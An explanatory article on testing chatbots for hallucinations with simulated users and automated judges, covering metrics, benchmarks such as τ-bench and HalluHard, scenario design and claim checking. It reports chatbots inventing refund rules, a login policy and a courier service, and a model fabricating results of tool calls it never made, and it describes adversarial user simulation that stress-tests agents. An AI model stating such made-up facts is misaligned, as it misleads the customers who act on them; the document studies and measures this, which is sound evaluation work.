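# Testing chatbots for hallucinations with simulated users and automated judges, compared with human review

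## What is an automated conversation tester, and what is it looking for?

An automated conversation tester is a program that talks to a chatbot before the public does and marks the mistakes in its answers. The chatbot, together with its instructions, documents and tools, is the *system under test*. The tester has two parts, usually both language models (software that writes text by predicting one word after another). The *simulated user* plays a person who wants something from the chatbot, and the *judge* reads what the chatbot wrote and returns a verdict. When testing for hallucinations, the judge looks for statements that the chatbot presents as fact but that the relevant evidence does not support.

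Suppose an online shop refunds unused goods within 30 days of delivery and makes no exception for presents. The shop's engineers write a *scenario* in which a customer received a kettle as a present six weeks ago, has never used it, knows the order number and wants the money back. They give this scenario to a language model and tell it to play the customer. This simulated user writes that it would like to return a kettle. The chatbot asks when the parcel arrived. The simulated user answers that it arrived about six weeks ago and that the kettle was a present. The chatbot replies that this is no problem because customers can return presents for a full refund within 60 days.

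The tester stores the exchange as a transcript. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also counts the system's tool calls and intermediate results as part of the transcript, so it would show whether the chatbot opened the refund policy. The judge then receives the transcript and the policy. It picks out the checkable statement, or *claim*, that customers can return presents within 60 days, and compares it with the *source*, the material it has to check against, which here is the policy. The policy has a 30-day limit and no rule about presents, so the verdict is "unsupported". At this point, nobody at the shop has read the transcript and no customer has acted on the chatbot's answer.

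In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of program the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model. A case involving Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, is clearer on that point. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Cursor's AI support bot had attributed a run of unexpected logouts to a new login policy that did not exist.

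### Why ordinary software tests fail

An ordinary software test checks that an input produces an expected result, such as a correct password logging the user in. *How to Test Conversational AI* (Bolineni, 2026) describes applying this kind of test to a chatbot that is asked twice how to reset a password. The chatbot may first point to the "Forgot Password" option on the login page, then describe the same option in other words and mention an email with instructions. Both answers are acceptable, but a word-for-word comparison rejects at least one of them.

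The variation is partly by design. A language model normally picks each next word at random, favoring more probable words. Engineers can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines the variation that remains. In the lab's experiment, according to *GYROval* (2026), 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. When the lab used routines that batching doesn't affect, all 1,000 texts were identical. A shop that rents its model from a provider can rarely do this, so it has to run each scenario several times and count how often each result occurs.

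Even if the answers were identical, testers would still face the harder problem that each user turn depends on the last reply. The simulated customer mentioned the six weeks because the chatbot asked about delivery. If it had asked for the order number instead, a scripted "about six weeks ago" would have made no sense. With only three plausible replies at each step, a five-step conversation can take 243 courses, which is too many to script for a test about one kettle. Testing isolated questions would miss the errors that accumulate over a conversation. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinations became more frequent in later turns, as models built on their own earlier mistakes. Testers therefore use a simulated user, which writes each message after reading the chatbot's last reply.

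### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the text being translated. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true, and many later authors use it for any fluent falsehood. To show how these definitions conflict, the paper describes a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose stating,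 before counting any hallucinations, which reference to judge truth against and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

It helps to distinguish three kinds of fault in a shop's chatbot. An *unfaithful statement* is a hallucination judged against material the chatbot was given, such as retrieved documents or a company policy. The 60-day rule for presents is an example. A *factual error* is a claim that is false about the world, whatever material the chatbot was given, such as telling a customer who is moving to Amsterdam that Dutch sockets supply 110 volts, when they supply 230. A *procedural error* is a departure from the required steps of a conversation. For example, the chatbot might skip a required check of the order number before granting a valid refund, even though everything it writes could be true.

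*DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) calls this last fault "procedural hallucination". It includes following the wrong procedure, skipping or repeating steps, pursuing a different goal, and letting a competing instruction interrupt the task. In one of the paper's examples, a user who wants to view an apartment has just given his name as Mark, and the system asks him to confirm that his name is Mark. A judge that checks claims one at a time would miss this mistake. "Procedural error" is a safer term, because an agent can make such mistakes without saying anything false.

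The distinction between unfaithful and false answers causes more trouble in practice. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two criteria. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims lacks support in the reference, while under a factual-correctness criterion it is one only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue. Both criteria flag a plainly wrong answer, but they disagree when a correct answer adds something true that the reference does not contain. For example, if the chatbot says that vinegar removes limescale from kettles and the shop's documents never mention limescale, the statement is true but unfaithful. Whether such statements are acceptable is a business decision that the shop has to make before it writes the judge's instructions.

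The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 on Monday, but on Tuesday the chatbot still uses the old file. It promises 30 days, which matches the file but is false. A judge that checks the answer against the same old file will pass it, however good the judge is.

*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, uses another definition. It counts output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it has been given, and treats factual truth as a separate matter. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is not hallucinating. The distinction is useful to people who want to know why models fail, but it gives a shop little help because the customer is misinformed either way.

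### When to check, and who checks

Checking a chatbot for hallucinations involves two choices, when to check and who does the checking. The check can use simulated conversations before release or real ones afterwards, and either a machine or a person can do it. All four combinations exist, but comparisons of "automated testing" with "manual review" usually treat the two choices as one.

| | A machine checks | A person checks |
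|---|---|---|
| **Before release, on simulated conversations** | Automated conversation testing: the judge reads what the simulated user drew out of the system | Staff read the transcripts of simulated conversations, often to find out whether the judge can be trusted |
| **After release, on real conversations** | Automated monitoring: a judge reads live or stored conversations with customers | Manual review: people read transcripts of real conversations after they took place |

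Simulated customers (the table's top row) and automated judges (its left column) have separate benefits. Simulated customers let the shop catch the 60-day rule before any real customer relies on it, even if a person reads every transcript. An automated judge can read ten thousand transcripts overnight, whether the customers are simulated or real. An experiment that compares a judge with human readers on the same transcripts therefore shows how the judge differs from those readers, but not whether simulated customers raise the same problems as real ones.

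### Counting hits and misses

Suppose the judge has ruled on 1,000 claims from the shop's simulated conversations, and careful people have then checked every one.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Correct statement** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of statements that are hallucinations, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of hallucinations that the judge flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of correct statements that the judge does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Some authors, including Valjakka and colleagues, report the false-negative rate (100% minus recall, here 20%) and the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity, here 10%).

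So a judge that is right about 89% of the claims still raises more false alarms than true ones, because correct statements outnumber hallucinations nine to one. If the shop improves its chatbot until only 1% of claims are hallucinations, and the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, the judge will flag 107 claims in 1,000, of which only 8 will be hallucinations. Its precision will fall to about 7%. The shop also can't use the share of flagged claims as the hallucination rate. In the table, the judge flags 17% of claims, but only 10% are hallucinations.

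The prevalence of hallucinations also depends on whether you count by claim or by conversation. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are hallucinations, independently of one another, then about 18% of its conversations with ten claims contain at least one.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance alone would produce. In the table, the judge and the people agree on 89% of claims. Two raters who flagged claims at random, one 17% of the time and the other 10%, would agree on 76.4%, mostly because both would let most claims pass. The judge and the people therefore agree 12.6 percentage points more than chance, out of a possible 23.6, which gives a kappa of 0.53. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa can also compare two people. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, two annotators who independently labelled the same 300 answers reached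 0.81.

### From rule-based users to τ-bench

Simulated users are older than the chatbots they now test. *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) traces them back to a 1997 program that guessed the user's next move from the system's last one but could not stick to a goal. The rule-based simulators of the 2000s solved that problem. The best known, from 2007, starts with a goal hidden from the system under test and keeps a stack of things still to say, which it updates after every turn (*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, 2018). People had to write the rules by hand for each subject, and the results sounded scripted. In 2023 researchers began to give language models a goal and a few sample dialogues and have them play the user. That same year, Zheng and colleagues published an influential study of language models as judges of other models' answers.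 Since 2024, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) have combined language-model users with automatic scoring.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the most important benchmark for the evidence on simulated users. It was built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, and has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a delivered order or changing a reservation. The system under test has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the system passes a task if the database ends in exactly the state that the answer key prescribes and the system's replies contain certain required pieces of information, which a program checks by matching strings of text.

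No judge reads the conversation, so τ-bench measures whether the system completed the task but not whether everything it wrote was true. A chatbot could invent a 60-day rule for presents halfway through, later refuse the refund for the right reason, and still pass. Findings from τ-bench are therefore only indirectly relevant to hallucination testing, for what they show about simulated users.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, pass^k, which is the probability that a system succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. A system that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The stricter score is closer to what a company wants to know before it lets the system handle refunds. In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks. Scores have since risen a good deal. *τ-Voice*, a later benchmark in the same family, reports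 85% for GPT-5 on 278 tasks in text.

An exact answer key can be wrong. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the rest had faults such as incorrect keys, keys that contradicted the airline's policy, or vague instructions. On the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the automatic check marked it as a failure. Sierra's τ³-Bench, the 2026 version, includes corrections from users of the benchmark and adds tasks that require searching large collections of company documents.

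Fan and colleagues' HalluHard, from early 2026, uses a simulated user and a judge to measure hallucination. It starts from 950 difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming. The simulated user, a language model, reads each answer and asks a natural follow-up, and the system under test must cite sources for its factual claims. The judge assesses each programming answer as a whole. For the other subjects, it extracts the claims, fetches the cited sources and checks whether each source exists and supports what the answer attributes to it. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the judge could check. The strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a rate of about 30%. This figure doesn't estimate how often a shop's refund chatbot would hallucinate, because Fan and colleagues chose questions on which models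 were likely to fail.

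## How does a program play the part of the user?

For each turn, the simulated user receives its written instructions and the conversation so far, and returns the customer's next message. A short program around it passes messages back and forth:

```
for each scenario in the suite:
    repeat n times:
        reset the stand-in services to the scenario's starting state
        dialogue, transcript = empty, empty
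        repeat at most max_turns times:
            message = simulated_user(goal, persona, facts, dialogue)
            if message is the stop signal: leave the inner loop
            reply, tool_calls = system_under_test(message)
            add message and reply to dialogue
            add message, tool_calls and reply to transcript
        judge(transcript, source)
```

The program keeps two records, one for the simulated user and one for the judge. The simulated user sees the dialogue, which contains only what a customer would see, while the judge sees a transcript that also includes the tool calls. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a testing system at Meta that works this way. Its simulated user never sees the agent's instructions, retrieved documents or reasoning. A simulated customer who could read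 the refund policy would stop making the mistakes that real customers make.

The judge can also work during the conversation. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, by Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, a judge labels each reply before the simulated driver speaks again. Once a reply shows a certain kind of failure, the program stops trying to provoke it and moves on to another.

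### One conversation in four turns

Suppose the online shop also has a postage page, where it tells customers to pay for posting returns. An engineer wants to know whether the chatbot uses this page. She writes a scenario in which the goal is to return an unused toaster and the persona is friendly and brief. The facts are that the toaster arrived three weeks ago, the order number is 4471, and the customer wrongly believes the shop sends a free courier. She tells the simulated user to begin vaguely and to mention the courier only after the chatbot has accepted the return.

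The simulated user first writes that it bought something it doesn't need and asks what it can do. The chatbot searches the shop's documents for "unwanted item", finds the refund policy, and asks what the item is and when it arrived. In the second turn, the simulated user says the item is a toaster, three weeks old and never used. The chatbot correctly answers that this is within the 30 days and asks for the order number. In the third turn, the simulated user gives the number and asks what time the courier usually comes. The chatbot replies that the courier will collect the parcel free of charge between nine and five on the next working day. In the fourth turn, the simulated user asks whether to print a label, and the chatbot says the courier will bring one. The simulated user has now done everything in its scenario, so it outputs the stop signal next.

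The shop has no courier, so the third reply contains an unfaithful statement and the fourth adds another. The vague opening led to a search that found the refund policy but missed the postage page. The customer then asked about the time as if there were a courier, which let the chatbot give a smooth answer without searching again. If the customer had asked who pays for return postage, the chatbot would probably have found the right page. The transcript shows the single search, so the engineer knows where to start looking for the cause.

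The simulated user in *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, similarly works through a series of aims before it asks the test question.

### Where scenarios come from

When the engineer writes scenarios by hand, she controls which rule each conversation tests and knows the right answer in advance. The most useful tests are often at the points where the right answer changes. *AdaT²* (2026) takes this idea from ordinary software testing and applies it to agents' policies. In one example, a bank's agent may change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. A customer who gets one right and a customer who gets two right would test that rule better than a dozen customers who get all four. For the shop, the equivalent is a return on day 30 and another on day 31.

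A language model can write scenarios much faster. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) fills a template with a customer profile, a goal and material such as product catalogues and lists of common questions. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a short description of the chatbot, from which it generates users with an age, a personality, a way of talking and a task. But a model working from the shop's documents will tend to write questions that those documents answer, so it is unlikely to produce a case like the toaster customer's free courier, which appears in none of them.

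Someone testing for hallucinations would want to keep some questions that the documents don't cover, to see whether the chatbot admits that it doesn't know. Mayr and colleagues limited such questions, which made sense for their purpose. Their simulated tourists kept asking a Cambridge tourist chatbot about hotel room amenities, which it had no information on, so the researchers added this limitation to the description to keep those questions from dominating the results.

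The third method distils scenarios from real transcripts. Luo and Gao's program extracts what the customer wanted, the facts they supplied and their tone. The simulated user must make every original request and no new ones, because changing the task could make the agent look better or worse than it is. Replaying the customer's exact words would fail, as any fixed script does, once a new version of the agent replies differently. Distilled scenarios reflect real customers' requests and let engineers retest a fault after fixing it, but a new chatbot has no transcripts. Luo and Gao therefore also write instructions for cases that may be missing from the record, such as spam, odd spelling and unclear requests.

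### What the user reveals, and when

People rarely put everything they know into their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) imitates this by cutting a complete instruction into pieces, with the first piece stating the general aim. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses the same method, with a simulated user that chooses one more piece to reveal each turn. Luo and Gao's simulated user answers a question only if the scenario contains the answer, and otherwise leaves it unknown. Without that rule, the model playing the user might make up an order number to keep the conversation moving, and the agent would seem to be at fault for not finding the order.

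A simulated user that volunteers too much information can hide a fault. Lu and colleagues compare two simulated customers who tried to return the same item. One gave only its order number, and the shop's agent wrongly concluded that the order did not exist. The other had clicked through its account pages to find the number and gave other account details along with it, and the agent completed the return. This is one pair of conversations, but any scenario that tells the simulated user everything at the start carries the same risk.

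### Stand-ins for live services

A test shouldn't cancel real orders or pay out real refunds, so testers replace the live services with stand-ins. The simplest kind plays back recorded answers. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the agent writes the name of a tool and its input on a separate line and receives a pre-recorded result, which the customer does not see. Recordings take few resources and are identical in every run, but they cannot respond to an action that nobody anticipated. τ-bench can respond to such actions because it uses a database whose records change when the agent acts. *CARE* (2026) also uses a simulated business world that reacts to the agent. *CARE* gives every version of an agent the same starting state, simulated user, tools and judging procedure, so that engineers can attribute differences in results to the agents.

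Stand-ins for real services should sometimes fail. Lu and colleagues built stand-ins for the services that a simulated student operates, and these give realistic refusals, for instance when the student tries to move an exam that starts within the hour. In a hallucination test, stand-ins for the chatbot's own tools should sometimes fail too. If every order lookup succeeds, the test can't show whether the chatbot invents a delivery date when a lookup fails. The judge also has to see what the stand-in returned, because if the lookup gave 12 May and the chatbot told the customer 14 May, the tool record is the only evidence of the error.

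### When to stop, and how often to repeat

Mayr and colleagues let the simulated user end the conversation by writing a fixed code word when the chatbot has said goodbye or the conversation is getting nowhere. They also cap each conversation at 15 user turns for the tourist chatbot and 25 for an assistant that helps people set goals. They based both caps on the longest conversations people had with such systems, excluding extreme cases.

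The cap matters because general models are poor at recognizing the end of a conversation. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, compared where models stopped with where real users had stopped. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 100. GPT-4o scored about 1 when instructed to play a user, and the best instructed model scored 15.

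A simulated user can also stop too early. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, add a second model that prevents the conversation from ending while the agent still has an action to carry out or is waiting for a confirmation. *Found in Conversation* stops as soon as the assistant gives a correct answer, which suits its purpose of measuring whether the assistant can solve the task. The same rule would have ended the toaster conversation after the second turn, before the chatbot invented the courier. Negi and colleagues continue until the assistant has dealt with every request and at least half of the permitted turns are over. Since HalluHard found more hallucinations in later turns, a shop that lowers its cap on turns may lower its measured hallucination rate without improving the chatbot.

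Because replies vary, each scenario needs several runs. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, run each task five times and report τ-bench's pass^k next to a more lenient score, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

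pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose the shop counts a run as a success if it contains no hallucination, and four of five runs are clean. Then pass@4 is 100% but pass^4 is only 20%.

Finding a rare hallucination takes many runs. One that occurs in 10% of conversations has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs, and it takes 22 runs to raise that chance to 90%. Even 30 runs without it are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

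Some runs are worthless because the simulated user makes a mistake. For example, the agent can't complete a refund if the user never gives the order number. Sharma and colleagues have language models check whether the user supplied all the necessary information and behaved plausibly. The researchers discard invalid runs and try again, up to 15 times per task. This makes the scores fairer, but it adds another automated judge whose errors affect the result.

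### Cooperative and difficult users

A cooperative simulated user answers clearly, stays on the subject and waits patiently. Mayr and colleagues compared such users with deliberately difficult ones, who might be sarcastic, contradict themselves, change their minds or misunderstand the chatbot. One was a traveller who hid her requests in ironic remarks. Each kind of user held five sets of ten conversations with the tourist chatbot and with the goal-setting assistant. A detector built on GPT-4o then counted breakdowns, meaning replies that make it hard for the user to continue.

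| Average per ten conversations | Cooperative users | Difficult users |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal-setting assistant: breakdowns** | 4.2 | 30.8 |
| **Goal-setting assistant: conversations with a breakdown** | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| **Tourist chatbot: breakdowns** | 22.6 | 25.2 |
| **Tourist chatbot: conversations with a breakdown** | 6.8 | 9.2 |

Difficult users have a large effect on the goal-setting assistant. For the tourist chatbot, the increase in breakdowns is smaller than the variation between sets of conversations, and the difficult users also talked for longer. Per reply, the tourist chatbot broke down slightly less often with them (about 23 times per hundred replies, against 25), so difficult users don't expose more faults in every system. Breakdown counts also don't measure whether a chatbot's replies are true. The promise of a free courier would not count as a breakdown, because the customer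 can carry on with the conversation.

The counts also depend on the detector. Mayr and colleagues added a list of error types, such as ignored questions or repetition, to the detector's prompt and compared this version with an earlier prompt without the list. They tested both on conversations that people had already labelled. With GPT-4o, recall on 1,950 English replies rose from 73% to 82%, while precision fell from 74% to 72%. The new prompt also required answers in a fixed format, so the gain in recall may not be due to the list alone.

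Precision fell only slightly, but the new detector wrongly flagged more of the acceptable replies. People had labelled about 65% of these English replies as breakdowns, far more than a good chatbot would produce. Calculated from that share and the published figures, specificity fell from about 50% to 38%, meaning that the new detector flagged more than six in ten of the acceptable replies. It did better on 3,200 Japanese replies, where recall rose from 72% to 84% and specificity fell only from about 91% to 85%. Anyone who adds a list of errors to a judge's prompt should therefore check how many good answers the judge now flags.

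A simulated user can be difficult, but the test is fair only if the agent still gets the information it needs. Shim and colleagues simulated people who ask for unavailable services, wander off the subject, lose patience or send unfinished messages, and used a tracker to make sure the agent received all of that information. The study mainly measured task completion, but it also found a effect on hallucination. When users asked for things the tools could not do, such as booking a window seat through a system with no seat selection, the model Qwen3-235b more often made up results of tool calls it had never made. Its success rate on one benchmark fell from 78% to 62%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell by about three points, from 93% to 89%.

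Sharma and colleagues search for difficult user behaviours instead of choosing them in advance. Their program tries instructions for the simulated user, keeps those that make the agent fail without changing the customer's goal, and has a language model rewrite them, with 20 trial conversations per task. On τ-bench's shop tasks, the chance that Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded four times in a row fell from 32% to 10%. This result also measures task completion, and it applies to the worst plausible customer the search found for each task.

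In Negi and colleagues' in-car study, the share of failed conversations rose from 19% to 83% when simulated drivers followed strategies for provoking errors. Some of the increase came from harder requests, such as plans with three or more stops and little time. The researchers grouped the failures by similarity and found that ordinary drivers had triggered failures in 99% of the groups and provoking drivers in 97%. The judge checked whether the assistant followed instructions, remembered the context, planned sensibly and stayed safe, but did not check the assistant's facts against outside sources. A shop can use difficult users to find faults, but it needs a separate set of ordinary customers to estimate its usual hallucination rate.

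### Instructing a general model or training a special one

Most testers tell a general-purpose model to behave like a customer. This is quick, and the engineer can change the customer by changing the prompt. But developers have trained these models to be helpful assistants, and the models tend to act like assistants even when told to play a customer. In a 2025 test by Naous and colleagues, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise began answering its own question.

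The alternative is to train a model on what real users wrote. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. They also gave it a one-line summary of what each user wanted, so that testers could later steer it. UserLM-8b stayed in its role 94% of the time and scored 64 for ending conversations at the right point.

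They then had GPT-4o solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks for different simulated users, ten times each. Its task completion score was 75% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b also made the tasks harder by adding demands that were not in the original task, such as a particular name for a function. Real users may do this too, but it breaks Luo and Gao's rule against new requests, and a shop comparing two versions of its chatbot needs to test both on the same task.

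Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained the simulated user to assess each reply before responding to it. They used about 130,000 WildChat conversations. For every user message after the first, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote what the user might have been thinking, with a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the user was criticizing the assistant. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to produce this hidden assessment and then the message. For comparison, they trained other copies on the messages alone and gave a third set no further training, only instructions to play users.

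The results for the middle size, with 12 billion parameters, show the pattern:

| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Criticizes when real users did (F1) | Statistical similarity to real users' writing (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructed only** | 67 | 0.51 |
| **Trained on messages** | 74 | 0.77 |
| **Trained on messages and hidden assessments** | 73 | 0.86 |

Training helped on both measures. The hidden assessments made the writing more realistic at this size, though not at the largest. At all three sizes, the models trained on messages alone were slightly better at criticizing at the right moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was only given instructions, scored 79 for criticism, higher than any trained model. It had also written the training assessments and judged the results, which may have favoured it. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the trained models' ratings matched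 the users' better than those of instructed models of the same size, though only slightly at the largest size. The researchers also used the trained models' ratings to train an assistant, which did about as well as one trained with a separate judge and took less than half the computing.

None of these ratings can replace a check for hallucinations. The researchers told Gemini to include only problems a user could notice, such as a wrong format or an ignored instruction. The customer with the toaster would give the offer of a free courier five out of five, not knowing that the chatbot had made it up.

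### What a set of scenarios covers

Even a realistic simulated user can only test what its scenario leads it to bring up. If scenario *s* has probability *p<sub>s</sub>* of exposing a given fault in one run, and each scenario runs *n* times, the chance of missing the fault is the product of (1 − *p<sub>s</sub>*)^n over all scenarios. Raising *n* lowers this chance only if some *p<sub>s</sub>* is above zero. Suppose the chatbot invents an expiry date whenever someone asks about gift cards, but no simulated user ever does. Then every *p<sub>s</sub>* is zero, and the chance of missing the fault is 100% however many times each scenario runs.

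Testers therefore need some way to describe what their scenarios reach. Programmers can count which lines of an ordinary program their tests have run, but according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) there is no widely accepted equivalent for agents. Several partial measures exist:

- **Decisions.** *CARE* counts the points at which a fact or an action changes the correct decision. Fifty wordings of the same toaster refund count once, while a return on day 31 counts separately.
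- **Rules.** *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) measures the share of policy rules that at least a chosen number of tasks ask the agent to break. It counts only violations because nearly every task touches most of the rules in some way.
- **Situations.** *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026) sets out a grid of request types against events such as a correction or a cancellation. Testers can see the empty cells and decide which ones matter.
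- **Tools.** *AgentAssay* (2026) includes the share of available tools that the agent used at least once. If the tests trigger three of ten tools, this is 30%, however trivially the agent used them.

Lu and colleagues also measure how evenly the agent uses its tools. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of calls that go to tool *i*, and there are *N* tools, the score is

−Σ q<sub>i</sub> log₂ q<sub>i</sub> / log₂ N

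A simulated user can be scored by how evenly the chatbot's calls are spread across its tools. The score is 0 if every call goes to one tool and 1 if the calls are evenly spread. If one of four tools receives 70% of the calls and the others 10% each, the score is 0.68. In one set of tests, the simulated user with the highest score also exposed the most distinct failures, according to an automated judge. The score can miss hallucinations, though, because a chatbot can make up a courier without calling any tool.

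*Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) proposes checking a set of tests by planting faults in the chatbot and counting how many of them the tests detect. The shop could hide the gift-card page from its chatbot and see whether any simulated customer gets a wrong answer. If none does, the engineers know they need a scenario about gift cards, but they had to think of gift cards to plant that fault.

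## How does the evaluator decide that a statement is wrong?

After a simulated conversation, the judge can compare the transcript with an answer key, the shop's documents, the web, or a list of rules about how conversations should go. Each of these reveals only some kinds of error.

### Comparing the reply with a reference answer

The simplest method works when someone has already written down the right answer. For example, an engineer at the shop writes "no refund, because the limit is 30 days" for a customer who asks to return a kettle on day 31. The judge receives the question, this reference answer and the chatbot's reply, and decides whether the reply agrees with the reference. Because the judge is a language model, it can accept a reply that gives the same answer in other words.

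The method needs a reliable answer key, and one way to get it is to ask about yourself. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognize any mistake. He also had language models mark answers, and leading models identified known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

AA-Omniscience applies the method on a larger scale, with 6,000 expert-level questions. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Admitting uncertainty scores better than guessing wrongly. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude 4.1 Opus led an early comparison with 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44.

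A reference answer covers only the point its author had in mind. Suppose the chatbot correctly refuses the refund on day 31, then adds that the customer can have store credit, which the shop doesn't offer. The refusal matches the reference answer, so the judge passes the reply. The method also suits fixed questions better than conversations. The engineer can write down how a scenario should end, but she can't write a reference answer for every reply when she doesn't know what the simulated user will ask.

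### Checking each claim against the documents

To catch additions like the store credit, the judge has to go through everything the chatbot wrote. Suppose a customer wants to return an unused blender, and the chatbot replies:

> Yes, you can return it, because it arrived less than 30 days ago. You'll have to pay the return postage, which is £4.95. Your refund will arrive three working days after we receive the parcel. Would you like our address?

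The judge first extracts the claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "the blender". The first two sentences contain two claims each, and the question at the end contains none. For each claim, the judge then searches the shop's documents, the tool records and the customer's messages for evidence, and gives a verdict.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
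|---|---|---|
| The blender arrived less than 30 days ago | Order record: delivered 12 days ago | Supported |
| Customers can return unused goods within 30 days of delivery | Refund policy: the same rule | Supported |
| The customer pays for return postage | Postage page: the same rule | Supported |
| Return postage costs £4.95 | Postage page: no price | Unsupported |
| The refund arrives three working days after the parcel | Payments page: ten working days | Contradicted |

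Two of the five claims are hallucinations, so the reply has a hallucination rate of 40%.

A mistake at any step changes this score. If the judge misses the price when it extracts the claims, the rate falls to one in four, and no later step can recover the missing claim. If its search misses the postage page, the judge also flags the third claim, and the rate rises to 60% even though the chatbot was right about who pays. The judge can also flag a true claim if it is given only the pages that the chatbot retrieved, because the supporting information may be on another page.

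This method can't detect outdated documents or omissions by the chatbot. For example, if the shop refunds only goods in their original box and the chatbot doesn't mention this, everything it says about dates and postage may be true, but a customer who threw the box away won't get a refund.

### What to divide by

The blender reply has a hallucination rate of 40% if the shop counts claims, but 100% if it counts replies, since the only reply contains a hallucination. Over many conversations, this choice can change which chatbot looks better. Suppose the shop tests two versions of its chatbot in 100 conversations each, with four replies per conversation, and version B writes longer replies.

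| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated claims** | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |
| **Replies with a hallucination** | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| **Conversations with a hallucination** | 25 of 100 (25%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Version B has the lower error rate per claim only because it makes more true statements along with its mistakes. A shop that wants to know how many customers will hear something false should measure the share of conversations that contain a false statement. That share rises as conversations get longer, so the comparison is fair only if each version's test conversations are about as long as its conversations with real customers would be.

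Published figures show the same effect. Aigazine, a news site, reported that in OpenAI's own tests, about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for the previous model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, were 1.5% and 8.8%. The rate of incorrect claims therefore fell by almost half, while the rate of responses with a major error fell by about a third.

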